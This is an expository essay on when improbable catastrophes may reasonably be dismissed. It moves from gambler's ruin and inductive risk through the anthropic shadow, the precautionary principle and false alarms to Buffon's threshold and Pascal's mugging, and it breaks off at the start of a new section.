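According to Peirce's *Lowell Lecture VI*, a player with *c* dollars in an even game has a *c* ÷ (*c* + *n*) chance of winning another *n* dollars before going broke. Because the game is fair, his expected gain (*n* times the chance of winning it) must equal his expected loss (*c* times the chance of losing it). A player with $100 who wants to win another $900 has a 10% chance. If he never stops playing, *n* has no limit and his chance of escaping ruin falls to zero. Peirce also considered a player with unlimited credit, who is certain to get ahead eventually. Self-correction is likewise safe for someone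 who can survive any loss and keep going.

The danger can build up in the same way from year to year. If a fatal event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Someone who says every January that it will not happen this year has a 99% chance of being right each time, but there is a 63% chance that it happens within the century. With an annual chance of 0.1%, the chance of survival is about 90% over a century and about 37% over a thousand years. The break-even calculation for a precaution that lasts a century should therefore compare its cost with the risk over the whole century, however small the annual risk.

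Peirce went too far when he said that every gambler must go broke if he plays long enough, and that the same is true of insurance companies. This is true of a fair game, but not of every favourable one. A gambler who starts with $10 and has a 55% chance of winning each $1 bet has only about a 13% chance of ever going broke, because his money usually grows enough to cover later losing streaks. Similarly, an annual risk that starts at 1% and halves every year adds up to only about 2% over all future time. A community can therefore survive indefinitely if it keeps reducing its risks quickly enough, but people are unlikely to reduce a risk they have dismissed.

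### How sure is sure enough?

A person might accept all this about precautions and still insist that what she believes should depend only on the evidence. The American philosopher Richard Rudner disagreed, at least about what scientists accept. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, reasoned as follows:

1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept and reject hypotheses.
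2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their job.

Rudner compared two hypotheses from industrial quality control: that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. We should want much better evidence about the drug. Rudner also thought it would be instructive to know how certain the Manhattan Project scientists wanted to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur, and whether they had consciously considered the question in this form.

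Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk", and Heather Douglas has used the concept to argue against the idea that science should be free of values. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, she recalls that philosophers had tried to protect science from values by distinguishing the discovery of an idea from its justification, in which only reason and evidence were supposed to count. This distinction does not answer Rudner's argument, because his argument applies to justification itself.

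The philosopher Richard Jeffrey agreed with Rudner that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, but he drew the opposite conclusion. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he argued that scientists should therefore neither accept nor reject hypotheses. They should report how probable the hypotheses are and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Jeffrey discussed the hypothesis that a polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might be good enough for someone who wants to inject mice with the vaccine but not for someone who wants to give it to children, so no single standard of evidence can serve both. Jeffrey's proposal fits the break-even calculation well, because the scientist supplies *p* and the person deciding supplies *C* and *L*.

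Rudner anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, and so still had to decide that her evidence was good enough. This seems weaker than his main argument, since a person can be 90% confident of something without first accepting a separate claim about her confidence. But scientists also have to decide which data to trust and when to stop checking, and the harm a mistake could do is surely relevant to both. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form their results have to take. An adviser who has to choose between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" may well have to consider which mistake would be worse.

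Someone who relies on the pooh-pooh argument can't use Jeffrey's solution, because the argument gives her no probability to report. She also applies the same standard of evidence to the drug as to the buckles, since in both cases she only needs to have heard of no problems. Rudner would want her to have better evidence before she says "never" about the drug, while Jeffrey would want her to estimate the chance instead.

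### The anthropic shadow

People who estimate the chance of a catastrophe usually start with the historical record, but nobody can find a past event that would have prevented them from existing. A selection effect may therefore distort the record, because only some histories leave anyone to observe them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people underestimate the danger from events such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions.

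To illustrate the calculation, suppose that over some long period each of a thousand planets has a 50% chance of a huge eruption, and that its intelligent species, or the ancestors of that species, would survive one only 10% of the time. About 500 planets have no eruption, and about 50 of the 500 that have one keep their inhabitants. Of the roughly 550 planets where anyone is left to study geology, only about 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times as high.

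In general, if *P* is the chance of the event and *Q* is the chance of surviving it, the proportion of surviving planets with such an event in their past is *PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*). The deadlier the event, the smaller this proportion. If nobody ever survives, no observer finds such an event in their planet's past, however dangerous the universe is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly extinguish humanity. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of the past that nobody could observe.

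They think that the Earth's craters may show the effect. None of the very large craters is recent, but a large enough recent impact would have left nobody to look for its crater. The bias should matter only for hazards whose frequency is still uncertain and is estimated mainly from traces on Earth. It should hardly affect estimates of the chance that a black hole will pass through the solar system, because astronomers base these on what they know about the surrounding part of the galaxy.

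### Looking outside the shadow

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already looked for evidence free of this bias. The most direct way to find it is to study objects whose destruction would not have affected life on Earth. If some natural process often turned planets into black holes, for example, it should have destroyed some of Earth's neighbours. Astronomers can tell from the orbits of the other planets that this has not happened to any of them in the past 4.6 billion years.

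This method does not work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it destroy another star, because the light from that event would arrive at the same moment as the destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, regions of space would rarely last long enough to produce a planet that late, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. If decay reached a region after one billion years on average, for instance, the region would be about 60 times less likely to last 9.1 billion years than 5 billion.

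They combined this with an estimate of when habitable planets form, and ruled out an average wait of less than 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence and less than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence. They did not need to know how long intelligent life takes to evolve on a planet, because that factor drops out of the calculation.

The physicist Adrian Kent objected that this reasoning fails for most catastrophes. In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, he points out that an asteroid cannot destroy a planet that does not yet exist. If the danger begins only once a planet has formed, planets that formed early and late are equally likely to survive their first few billion years, so the formation date is not evidence about the danger. Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for spotting loopholes in their first version, and their extended paper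 uses the formation date only to set an upper limit on the rate of vacuum decay, which would also stop new planets from forming.

### How long humanity has lasted

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, tested how much the selection effect could matter for humanity as a whole. They started from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes produce extinction at a constant rate *μ* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−*μt*). At a rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in a million, so they considered a rate that high almost ruled out. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is about one in ten, which gives a lower but less certain limit. The 3/*n* rule for a clean record, applied to 200,000 years, gives a limit between these two, about 1 in 67,000.

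They then considered that people cannot study their own past until they have developed language, writing and science. Perhaps the extinction rate is high and our ancestors were lucky to survive until someone could ask the question. In their simplest model, where this development can happen at any time with a constant probability, correcting for this effect changes the limits by less than a factor of two, because a high extinction rate leaves a species little time to develop science. If the average wait for extinction were 1,000 years, the few species that developed science would usually have done so very early, and their history would be much shorter than ours.

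The bias becomes severe only if early development is practically impossible. If every species like ours needed exactly 200,000 years to develop, every observer would find a history at least that long, whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible, partly because signs of modern human behaviour appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe.

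They also checked their limits against evidence that does not depend on human survival. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. Human-like species have typically lasted several hundred thousand years. Ćirković and colleagues had suggested that the eruption of Toba in Indonesia, some 74,000 years ago, might have nearly wiped out humanity. But people in South Africa seem to have thrived before and after it, and most of the great apes show no sign of a population collapse then. If humans had survived only by extraordinary luck, we would expect other species to have suffered more.

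### Thomas's case against the shadow

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that no correction is necessary, because survival is evidence that the world is fairly safe and the case for the shadow leaves this evidence out.

Go back to the eruptions that kill everyone nine times out of ten. A species has lived through eleven periods and finds that an eruption occurred in one of them. It wants to know whether the chance per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Two pieces of evidence point in opposite directions:

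- **One eruption in eleven periods:** Among species that have survived, this is about 3.9 times as likely if the true chance is 1 in 2, because survivors of a dangerous world tend to have had unusually few eruptions.
- **Survival through eleven periods:** This is about 281 times as likely if the true chance is 1 in 11. Out of 1,000 such planets, about 391 would keep their inhabitants, compared with one or two if the chance were 1 in 2.

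The combined evidence favours 1 in 11 by about 72 to 1. The species would get the same ratio if it ignored the selection effect and treated the eruptions like heads in a series of coin tosses. The deadliness of an eruption doesn't affect the comparison because, given the number of eruptions, the chance of having survived them is the same on both hypotheses. Thomas thinks Ćirković and colleagues consider the evidence from the number of eruptions but neglect the evidence from survival.

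Thomas argues that survival can count as evidence even for people who could not have observed anything else, which a defender of the shadow might deny. Thomas compares a human called Jack with a Martian called Jill, who studies the Earth from a planet with no eruptions. Jill would still exist if everyone on Earth had died, so she can obviously treat their survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts about both planets. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that would be evidence about volcanoes.

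The usual comparison is with a fishing net that has six-inch holes. Someone who catches only large fish in it learns nothing about how many small fish are in the pond. But Thomas points out that this depends on how the person got the net. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small fish. What all of a person's evidence suggests matters more than what they could not have observed.

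This seems right if we treat the Earth as a planet picked in advance, as Jill does. The case is harder if we suppose that there are a vast number of planets and that observers were bound to appear on any that survived. A Martian who searched a million planets for survivors and reported only the luckiest would give us much weaker evidence. Whether people on Earth should reason more like Jill or like someone who hears that report depends on how they should treat the fact that they exist. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, and Thomas acknowledges that his answer rests on a contentious choice.

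For natural extinction, the choice often makes little difference to the estimates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues changed their limits by less than a factor of two in their simplest model, and Thomas would not change them. Tegmark and Bostrom found with 95% confidence that vacuum decay happens, on average, at most about once every 2.5 billion years. Thomas's simpler method, which counts the universe's survival near Earth as evidence, raises that interval to 4.5 billion years.

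None of these calculations applies to dangers that people created only recently. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that 200,000 years of human survival is no evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons, which did not exist for almost all of that time. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would cause human extinction, then by his lower figure the chance of extinction was about 1 in 3,000 for that year alone. This is more than four times the highest rate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered compatible with humanity's long survival.

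## What would it cost to dismiss nothing?

A town with a list of 1,000 possible disasters can work out the price of guarding against them all. But in real life the list has no end, because people can invent disasters faster than anyone can check them. The best argument for dismissing improbable disasters by default is that someone who refused to dismiss any would have no time left for the real dangers.

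### The price of suspicion

Peirce had no time to investigate idle surmises about a man he had just met. Suppose a woman has 100 acquaintances and can think of 100 secret crimes each of them might have committed. That gives her 10,000 suspicions. If she spends ten minutes on each, she will need almost 1,700 hours, or most of a working year, and her early findings may be out of date by the time she finishes.

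She will also make mistakes. Suppose only one of the 10,000 suspicions is true, and her method always exposes a guilty person but wrongly incriminates an innocent one 1% of the time. She will make about 101 accusations, and about 100 of them will be false. People who have heard a few false accusations will stop listening, so they may well ignore the true one.

On the same blog, Anders Sandberg, who wrote *Don't Worry*, describes a similar problem with watchlists. Researchers who studied texts by seven civilian mass murderers found that two simple measures could cut the pool of suspects to 0.013% of its size while keeping all seven in it. In the United States this would still leave a watchlist of 41,000 people, and the country has had about 150 mass murders in 150 years. Nearly everyone on the list would be harmless, and each would take up time that an investigator could have spent on somebody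 else.

Sandberg also simulated an investigator who takes a quick first look at many cases and then examines some of them thoroughly. When the first look was perfectly accurate, 37% of the cases were worth examining, but only 19% were when its errors were as large as the real differences between cases. The investigator should therefore be more selective when her initial evidence is poor, which is roughly how Peirce treated the stranger.

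A person who dismisses nothing may also see things that are not there. Sandberg warns that people who look for signs of their favourite disaster will find them, as Earl Warren did when he took the absence of sabotage as a sign that sabotage was coming. And if a lack of evidence is never a good enough reason to drop a suspicion, she will have to keep most of her suspicions for life, because no evidence for them will ever appear.

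These costs are a good reason to spend no time on most surmises, but they don't make the surmises any less likely to be true. She also doesn't have to treat every surmise alike, and could look into ten and drop the other 9,990 if she had some way of choosing the ten.

### An army of demons

Choosing which risks to dismiss is harder than it sounds. Sandberg's example is the risk that somebody will summon a demon army and end the world. An unbeliever should give this a tiny probability, but not zero. Under Bayes's rule, evidence multiplies the odds, so odds of zero would stay at zero even if the unbeliever saw a demon army.

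But plenty of people think demons are real and dangerous, and they might know something the unbeliever does not. It seems modest to move a little in their direction. If he moves 1% of the way toward someone who is certain, his probability rises to about 1%, and a 1% chance that the world will end is worth investigating. He will then have to investigate the next New Age theory, and the next conspiracy theory, for the same reason.

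The trouble comes from moving 1% of the way toward another person's opinion, which is different from treating the opinion as evidence. Suppose the unbeliever starts at one in a trillion, and people are twice as likely to believe in dangerous demons if there are any. Their belief then raises his probability to two in a trillion. To get to 1%, he would have to think that such a belief was about ten billion times as likely in a world with demons as in one without, but people readily believe in demons whether or not demons exist.

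Sandberg considers the reply that believers owe their belief to faulty reasoning, so we don't need to share their judgment. He thinks this helps, but less than it seems, because we are also fallible when we explain away other people's beliefs. The Paris academicians had a plausible theory of why farmers told stories about falling stones, but stones really did fall.

He also suggests investigating risks in order of their apparent size. He thinks demon summoning would come up fairly early but would not take long to investigate. Few religious people believe that a curious demonologist could bring about the end of the world, since they expect God or fate to decide when it happens. If summoning were possible, there should also be smaller incidents, such as someone being filmed summoning a demon. These would very likely attract attention, so the lack of reports is good evidence against the risk.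 But many other odd risks would remain, and together they could take up any amount of effort.

Sandberg's most promising idea is to start with a way that the world might end and work backwards to what would have to happen first. One answer may rule out many stories at once. For example, if every story about a certain kind of explosion needs more energy than anyone can supply, we can dismiss them all without reading each one. Sandberg admits that some idiosyncratic risks would escape any general treatment.

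### Mere possibilities

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has studied what he calls mere possibility arguments, in which someone concludes what to do solely from the fact that an action might have a certain result. In his example, building a bridge between Sweden and Denmark might lead, through some unforeseeable chain of events, to a nuclear war. But so might not building it, and nobody has any reason to think one more likely than the other. The possibility of war is therefore no reason for or against building the bridge.

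Hansson proposes testing such arguments with two questions: whether the same action could just as plausibly have the opposite effect, and whether the alternative to the action could just as plausibly cause the harm. If the answer to either is yes, the possibilities cancel out. For instance, a laboratory experiment that might summon demons might just as plausibly banish some.

A possibility deserves attention when something breaks this symmetry. In work from 1996 onward, Hansson lists four features to look for:

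- **Unequal uncertainty.** One option leaves much more unknown than the other. A country that releases a foreign species of earthworm knows less about what will follow than a country that does not.
- **Novelty.** Unforeseen effects come mainly from things that nobody has tried before. A new substance in the upper atmosphere is new in a way that another bridge is not.
- **No limits in space or time.** If the effects could spread across the world or last for centuries, an unpleasant surprise could be much worse.
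- **Interference with a complex system in balance.** People who disturb an ecosystem or the atmosphere may be unable to restore it.

Hansson regards unequal uncertainty as necessary but not sufficient. The other three make a possibility more worrying.

People can apply all four before there is any sign that something has gone wrong, when the pooh-pooh argument would lead them to relax. For example, manufacturers began selling chemicals called CFCs for use in refrigerators around 1930, but chemists did not work out how they might destroy the ozone layer until 1974. In 1950, someone who relied on the pooh-pooh argument would have dismissed the idea that a refrigerant could damage the atmosphere. Someone using Hansson's list would have noticed that the gases were new, lasted for decades, and spread around the world. She would have made studying them a priority, though she would not yet have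 known that they were dangerous.

Many harmless inventions would also be on the list, such as mobile phones, which were new and spread to almost every country. Hansson's features are therefore better for deciding what to investigate than for deciding what to ban.

### The opposite default

Some people want to reverse the default and treat a possible harm as real until someone shows it isn't. This is one reading of the precautionary principle, which is now part of environmental law in Europe and elsewhere. The principle has many versions, and the United Nations has endorsed two very different ones.

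The weak version comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992, which states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for postponing cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for doing nothing, but a government that accepts it may still decide that a particular measure costs too much. Anyone who compares a risk's probability with the break-even probability already accepts the weak version.

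The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, contains a strong version of the precautionary principle. Under the Charter, if activities are likely to pose a significant risk to nature and people do not fully understand the possible harm, "the activities should not proceed". The most demanding form of the principle rules out any activity that anyone can imagine causing harm, unless its proponents prove that it is safe.

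In 2002 the American philosopher Neil Manson showed that the demanding form of the principle defeats itself. He divided the principle into three parts: how bad the damage must be, how much evidence there must be that the activity would cause it, and what people should then do. Suppose the damage must be catastrophic, a bare possibility is enough evidence, and the remedy is a ban. The ban itself might lead to a catastrophe, perhaps by ruining an economy and starting a war, so the principle also requires a ban on the ban. Manson compared this with an old objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they might win an infinite reward. The objection is that there might equally be a god who punishes believers.

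The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar objection with more ordinary examples. A new drug may have terrible side effects, but patients may die waiting for regulators to approve it. A country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal. If the strong principle forbids every option that carries a risk, it forbids all of them, including doing nothing. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful only because they overlook some of the risks. They notice dangers that come easily to mind and losses of what they already have, but pay less attention to benefits they never receive.

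### Repairing the principle

Two philosophers have tried to keep a principle with more force than the Rio version while avoiding this paralysis. Stephen Gardiner's proposal, from 2006, uses a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this is absurdly cautious, because anyone who followed it would never cross a road for pleasure. Gardiner borrows three conditions for using it from the political philosopher John Rawls:

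1. The people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.

A family with an untested new well and clean water next door meets all three conditions. They cannot say how likely the well water is to be poisonous, they gain almost nothing by drinking it, and they might die. If the nearest clean water were two days' walk away, the second condition would fail and they would have to weigh the dangers against each other.

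Gardiner adds that only realistic outcomes count. Without this condition, the family would also have to consider the possibility that the neighbour's water attracts demons. The condition is sensible, but people who disagree about whether demons exist will also disagree about whether this outcome is realistic, and Gardiner's conditions do not settle who is right.

Daniel Steel's 2015 version is more explicit about evidence. Steel requires a precaution to be proportional, which involves consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also be grounds for rejecting it. Efficiency means preferring, among the consistent precautions, the one with the least harmful side effects.

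One version calls for action whenever scientists can describe a plausible mechanism by which an activity would lead to catastrophe. Greenhouse gas emissions may well meet this standard. An immediate ban on all fossil fuels might meet it too, because farms and hospitals depend on them, and the ban would then fail the consistency test. A gradually rising carbon tax would pass unless someone could describe an equally plausible mechanism by which the tax would lead to catastrophe. Manson's imagined war no longer blocks everything, because a bare possibility does not count as a reason for or against acting.

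Steel's version seems the better fix, though it brings the principle close to Peirce's view, since a worked-out mechanism is positive evidence. The remaining difference is that Peirce described only when to stop dismissing a possibility, whereas Steel says what to do next. Neither would have helped with CFCs in 1950, when nobody had thought of a mechanism.

### How common are false alarms?

Critics of precaution often claim that it leads governments to spend heavily on nonexistent dangers. If this happens most of the time, dismissing too much may be better than dismissing too little. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) includes an attempt to count such cases. The agency's previous volume, in 2001, examined only missed dangers. Its editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution, but received none they considered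 suitable.

For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, in the new volume, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that someone had called false alarms. Most came from a handful of sources critical of such alarms. One was the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, a book by Lieberman and Kwon.

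A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the suspected danger and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the danger was not real. The phrase comes from a scale used in climate science, where it means a confidence of at least 67%. The researchers looked first for a verdict from an international scientific body, then for one from a national body, and then at the research itself. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

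| Verdict | Example |
|---|---|
| Real risk (about a third of the cases) | Acid rain, which harmed mountain forests of spruce and fir in the eastern United States |
| Evidence uncertain or disputed (about another third) | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Harmless in one respect but not in others | Nuclear power |
| Precaution that would create another risk | Removing nitrites from cured meat, where they prevent botulism |
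| False alarm (four cases) | Saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu, a disease of maize |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with misses and that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. They also suggest that some mistaken claims of a false alarm may come from companies that manufacture doubt about risks.

The count shows that critics call things false alarms too freely, since roughly 29 of their supposed false alarms were real dangers. But it does not show how often precaution is a mistake, because the 88 cases are not a random sample of all regulations or warnings. It also does not support the comparison with misses, because the agency chose the cases in its earlier volume for being misses.

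The standard of proof also keeps the number of false alarms low, because long-term harm to health is especially hard to rule out. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Under their rule, a regulation against a harmless substance counts as a false alarm only once there is good evidence that the substance is harmless. Without the unresolved cases, the share of false alarms rises from about 1 in 22 to about 1 in 8. Some of the unresolved cases may also turn out to be false alarms. In 2024 a review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer, even after ten years of use.

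Counting only scares that led to regulation excludes one of the most harmful on the list. A small study in 1998 suggested a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Large studies found none, but many British parents stopped having their children vaccinated. Health agencies went on recommending the vaccine, so the case does not count. Excluding it is reasonable when asking whether regulators overreact, but it leaves out much of the harm that alarms do to people.

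Another complaint about precaution comes from the American Council on Science and Health, which objects that many scares begin when laboratory rodents receive huge doses of a substance, and that people forget that the dose makes the poison. Saccharin is a fair example. Other critics, mentioned in a Cambridge Network commentary on the European Environment Agency's report, call the principle a blunt instrument for bludgeoning new technologies to death. The agency's *More or less precaution?* blames much of the opposition on vested interests and on scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something is harmful. This may explain why some critics object, but it does not answer the objection about rodent tests.

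### The epidemic that did not come

The swine flu case shows that acting on an alarm can be reasonable even if the alarm turns out to be false. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the virus of 1918–1919, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. Health officials also believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country and set aside $135 million for the vaccine. About 40 million of the country's 200 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never arrived. According to Hansen and Tickner, the programme caused some deaths and took resources away from other health risks.

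Influenza pandemics had cost the United States about $7 billion in 1957 and $3.9 billion in 1968. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss the size of the smaller one, the programme would have broken even at a pandemic probability of about 3.5%, counting only the money set aside for it. Officials had good reason to think the probability was higher. The calculation is too favourable to the programme, because no vaccine prevents every case and this one had harmful effects of its own, but the decision would not have been foolish even if the break-even probability had been several times as high.

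The government could also have produced the vaccine and stored it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, as one member of its vaccine committee suggested. A few members discussed this during a break and rejected it because distributing the doses would take too long. That was a reasonable concern, since in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks began. But a stockpile would have avoided most of the harm from a false alarm, and the committee never properly discussed the idea.

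The case of nitrites turned out better. In the late 1970s, American regulators had evidence that nitrites in bacon can form carcinogens, but a ban would have raised the risk of botulism. They ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add a form of vitamin C, which blocks the harmful reaction. The nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level, with no loss of protection against botulism.

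### Who has to prove what?

There was positive evidence for both bacon and influenza. When there is hardly any, people tend to argue about who has to supply it. The philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Yetter Chappell have had this argument about longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very distant future matter most. Longtermists often say that preventing human extinction now would make an enormous number of future lives possible. The number depends on how long humanity would last afterwards. If the risk of extinction stayed at 10% a century, humanity could expect to last only about ten more centuries. Many longtermists therefore rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon become very low and stay low.

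Thorstad considers this hypothesis implausible and thinks its supporters have not given enough evidence for it. Chappell replies that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable. Suppose an action is worth 1 if a theory with a probability of 99% is true, and a million if a rival theory with a probability of 1% is true. Its expected value is about 10,000. Someone who treats the likelier theory as certain will get 1, which is far too low. Chappell argues that a critic who wants to show that the stakes are low has to show that the high-stakes theory has a negligible probability, unless equally large stakes on the other side cancel it out.

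Thorstad answers that anyone can invent such a scenario. His example is the "time of carols" hypothesis, in which somebody ties up all future people and plays them Christmas carols without a break. This would be very bad, but he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Countless detailed stories can be told about the distant future, and most of them must have tiny probabilities because they cannot all be true together. So such a story should normally start with a negligible probability, and anyone who wants to give it 1% has to argue for that figure.

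Chappell thinks this misses his point, which was about how to calculate under uncertainty, not which number to use. He also objects to how Thorstad assigns the burden of proof, because people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and neither side may assume that its own starting point is correct until the other refutes it. Chappell is willing to dismiss some high-stakes stories himself, including the promises in Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger offers a vast reward for a small payment. But he finds it incredible that anyone could be nearly certain that people will not settle other star systems within two thousand years.

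Thorstad is right that naming a possibility doesn't give it any particular probability, and that 1% can sound more modest than it is. He divides the time of perils hypothesis into four claims: the risk this century is perhaps 10–20%, it will fall within a few centuries, it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and it will then stay low for a million years or longer. For the four together to have a probability of 1%, each would need a probability of about 32% given the ones before it, which is generous for a claim about the next million years.

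But a negligible probability needs support too. Thorstad suggests that even 10⁻¹⁵ may be too high for the four claims together. That would require an average probability of about 1 in 5,600 for each claim, which is hard to defend for the claim that the risk is high now, since many people have argued for it at length. Peirce's complaint about deriving probabilities from ignorance applies here too, because a lack of good evidence for a claim doesn't show that its probability is 10⁻¹⁵, just as it doesn't show that it is 1%.

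Hansson's tests would also reveal a difference between the two hypotheses, because people do not want to die and many will work to make the world safer, whereas hardly anyone wants to make all of humanity listen to carols. This breaks the symmetry between the time of perils and an invented story, though it does not show that the efforts will succeed or that their effects will last a million years. The carols hypothesis has a tiny probability because there are so many equally arbitrary things that a future tyrant might force people to hear. It is much harder to say what the equally arbitrary alternatives to a safer future would be, or how many there are.

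## Is any probability small enough to ignore whatever the stakes?

Thorstad and Chappell disagree about which stories deserve a negligible probability, but both are willing to dismiss some of them however much is at stake. Someone who adopts an ignoring threshold does this by rule, dismissing anything with a probability below, say, one in a million. She keeps the default in a limited form, because she can still dismiss most of what people imagine, but only if its probability falls below the threshold.

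### Buffon's man of 56

The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon proposed a famous early threshold in an essay of 1777. *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'* (Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca, 2010) is an English translation of the essay. Buffon looked for a risk that sensible people run without fear. His mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would live through the next 24 hours, and healthy men of that age do not worry about dying today. He concluded that any chance below about 1 in 10,000 should count as zero, whether people fear the event or hope for it. Buffon would have bet at even odds that a man who bought one ticket every day in a lottery with one prize and 10,000 blanks would die before winning.

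Buffon sent the idea to the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, who liked the method but thought 1 in 10,000 was too high. Many of the people who die on a given day were already ill and afraid, so Bernoulli thought the risk that healthy men ignore was closer to 1 in 100,000. Buffon conceded only that the threshold might be slightly lower than 1 in 10,000.

The historian Edward Gibbon made a better objection in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*. He agreed that people ignore such a chance but put this down to thoughtlessness. He asked whether we would be perfectly easy if a public lottery were about to pick someone to die at once, and one of the 10,000 tickets had our name on it. Over a year, Buffon's daily risk of 1 in 10,189 also adds up to about a 3.5% chance of dying, which is a good reason for a man to make a will.

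Others chose different numbers. *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, an old treatise for actuaries, notes that the Marquis de Condorcet used another method and got a very different result, and it calls any such fraction arbitrary. In the twentieth century, the mathematician Émile Borel thought that one person could ignore a chance of one in a million, roughly a Parisian's daily risk of dying in a traffic accident. He lowered the figure to 10⁻¹⁵ for humanity as a whole and to 10⁻⁵⁰ for the universe.

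American regulators have often treated a substance's risk as negligible if it adds less than one in a million to a person's lifetime chance of getting cancer. This is much stricter than Borel's figure of one in a million per day, which adds up to about 2.5% over 70 years. Even so, a substance at the regulators' limit could cause about 340 cancers if all 340 million Americans were exposed.

### Pascal's mugging

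Buffon and the regulators wanted to save people trouble over small risks, but philosophers who defend thresholds today mostly worry about enormous stakes. Yudkowsky devised the standard example, Pascal's mugging, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned it into a short dialogue in 2009. In it, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magical powers to repay you many times over tomorrow.

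Suppose the wallet holds $100 and you think there is one chance in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) that he will keep his word. If he promises benefits worth a million dollars, your expected gain is a billionth of a dollar, so you keep the wallet. But if he promises 10¹⁸ dollars' worth, your expected gain is $1,000, and by the break-even rule you should hand it over. If you reply that you now find him less credible, he can promise more.

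One answer is that the probability you give his story should fall at least as fast as his promise grows, so that the expected gain never becomes large. But a few symbols can express an unimaginably large number, and it is hard to see why adding another symbol should always make the story less believable by as large a factor as it increases the promise.

Hansson's symmetry test suggests another answer, that the stranger might just as well reward people who refuse. This works only if the two possibilities cancel almost exactly. If their probabilities differ by 10⁻³⁰ and the stakes are 10⁴⁰, the expected values still differ by 10¹⁰. Without a limit on the stakes, maximizing expected value lets whoever tells the most extravagant story determine every decision.

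Choices between charities can have the same structure. In an example from the online essay *Tiny probabilities of great value*, Charity A is certain to save one life, while Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Charity B saves ten lives on average, and many people would choose it. Charity Z has a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ lives, which is also ten on average. Anyone who chooses Charity Z lets the person Charity A would have saved die, and almost certainly saves nobody. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that, however tiny the probability, a large enough finite prize makes the gamble better than a certain modest good.

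### Two modern defences

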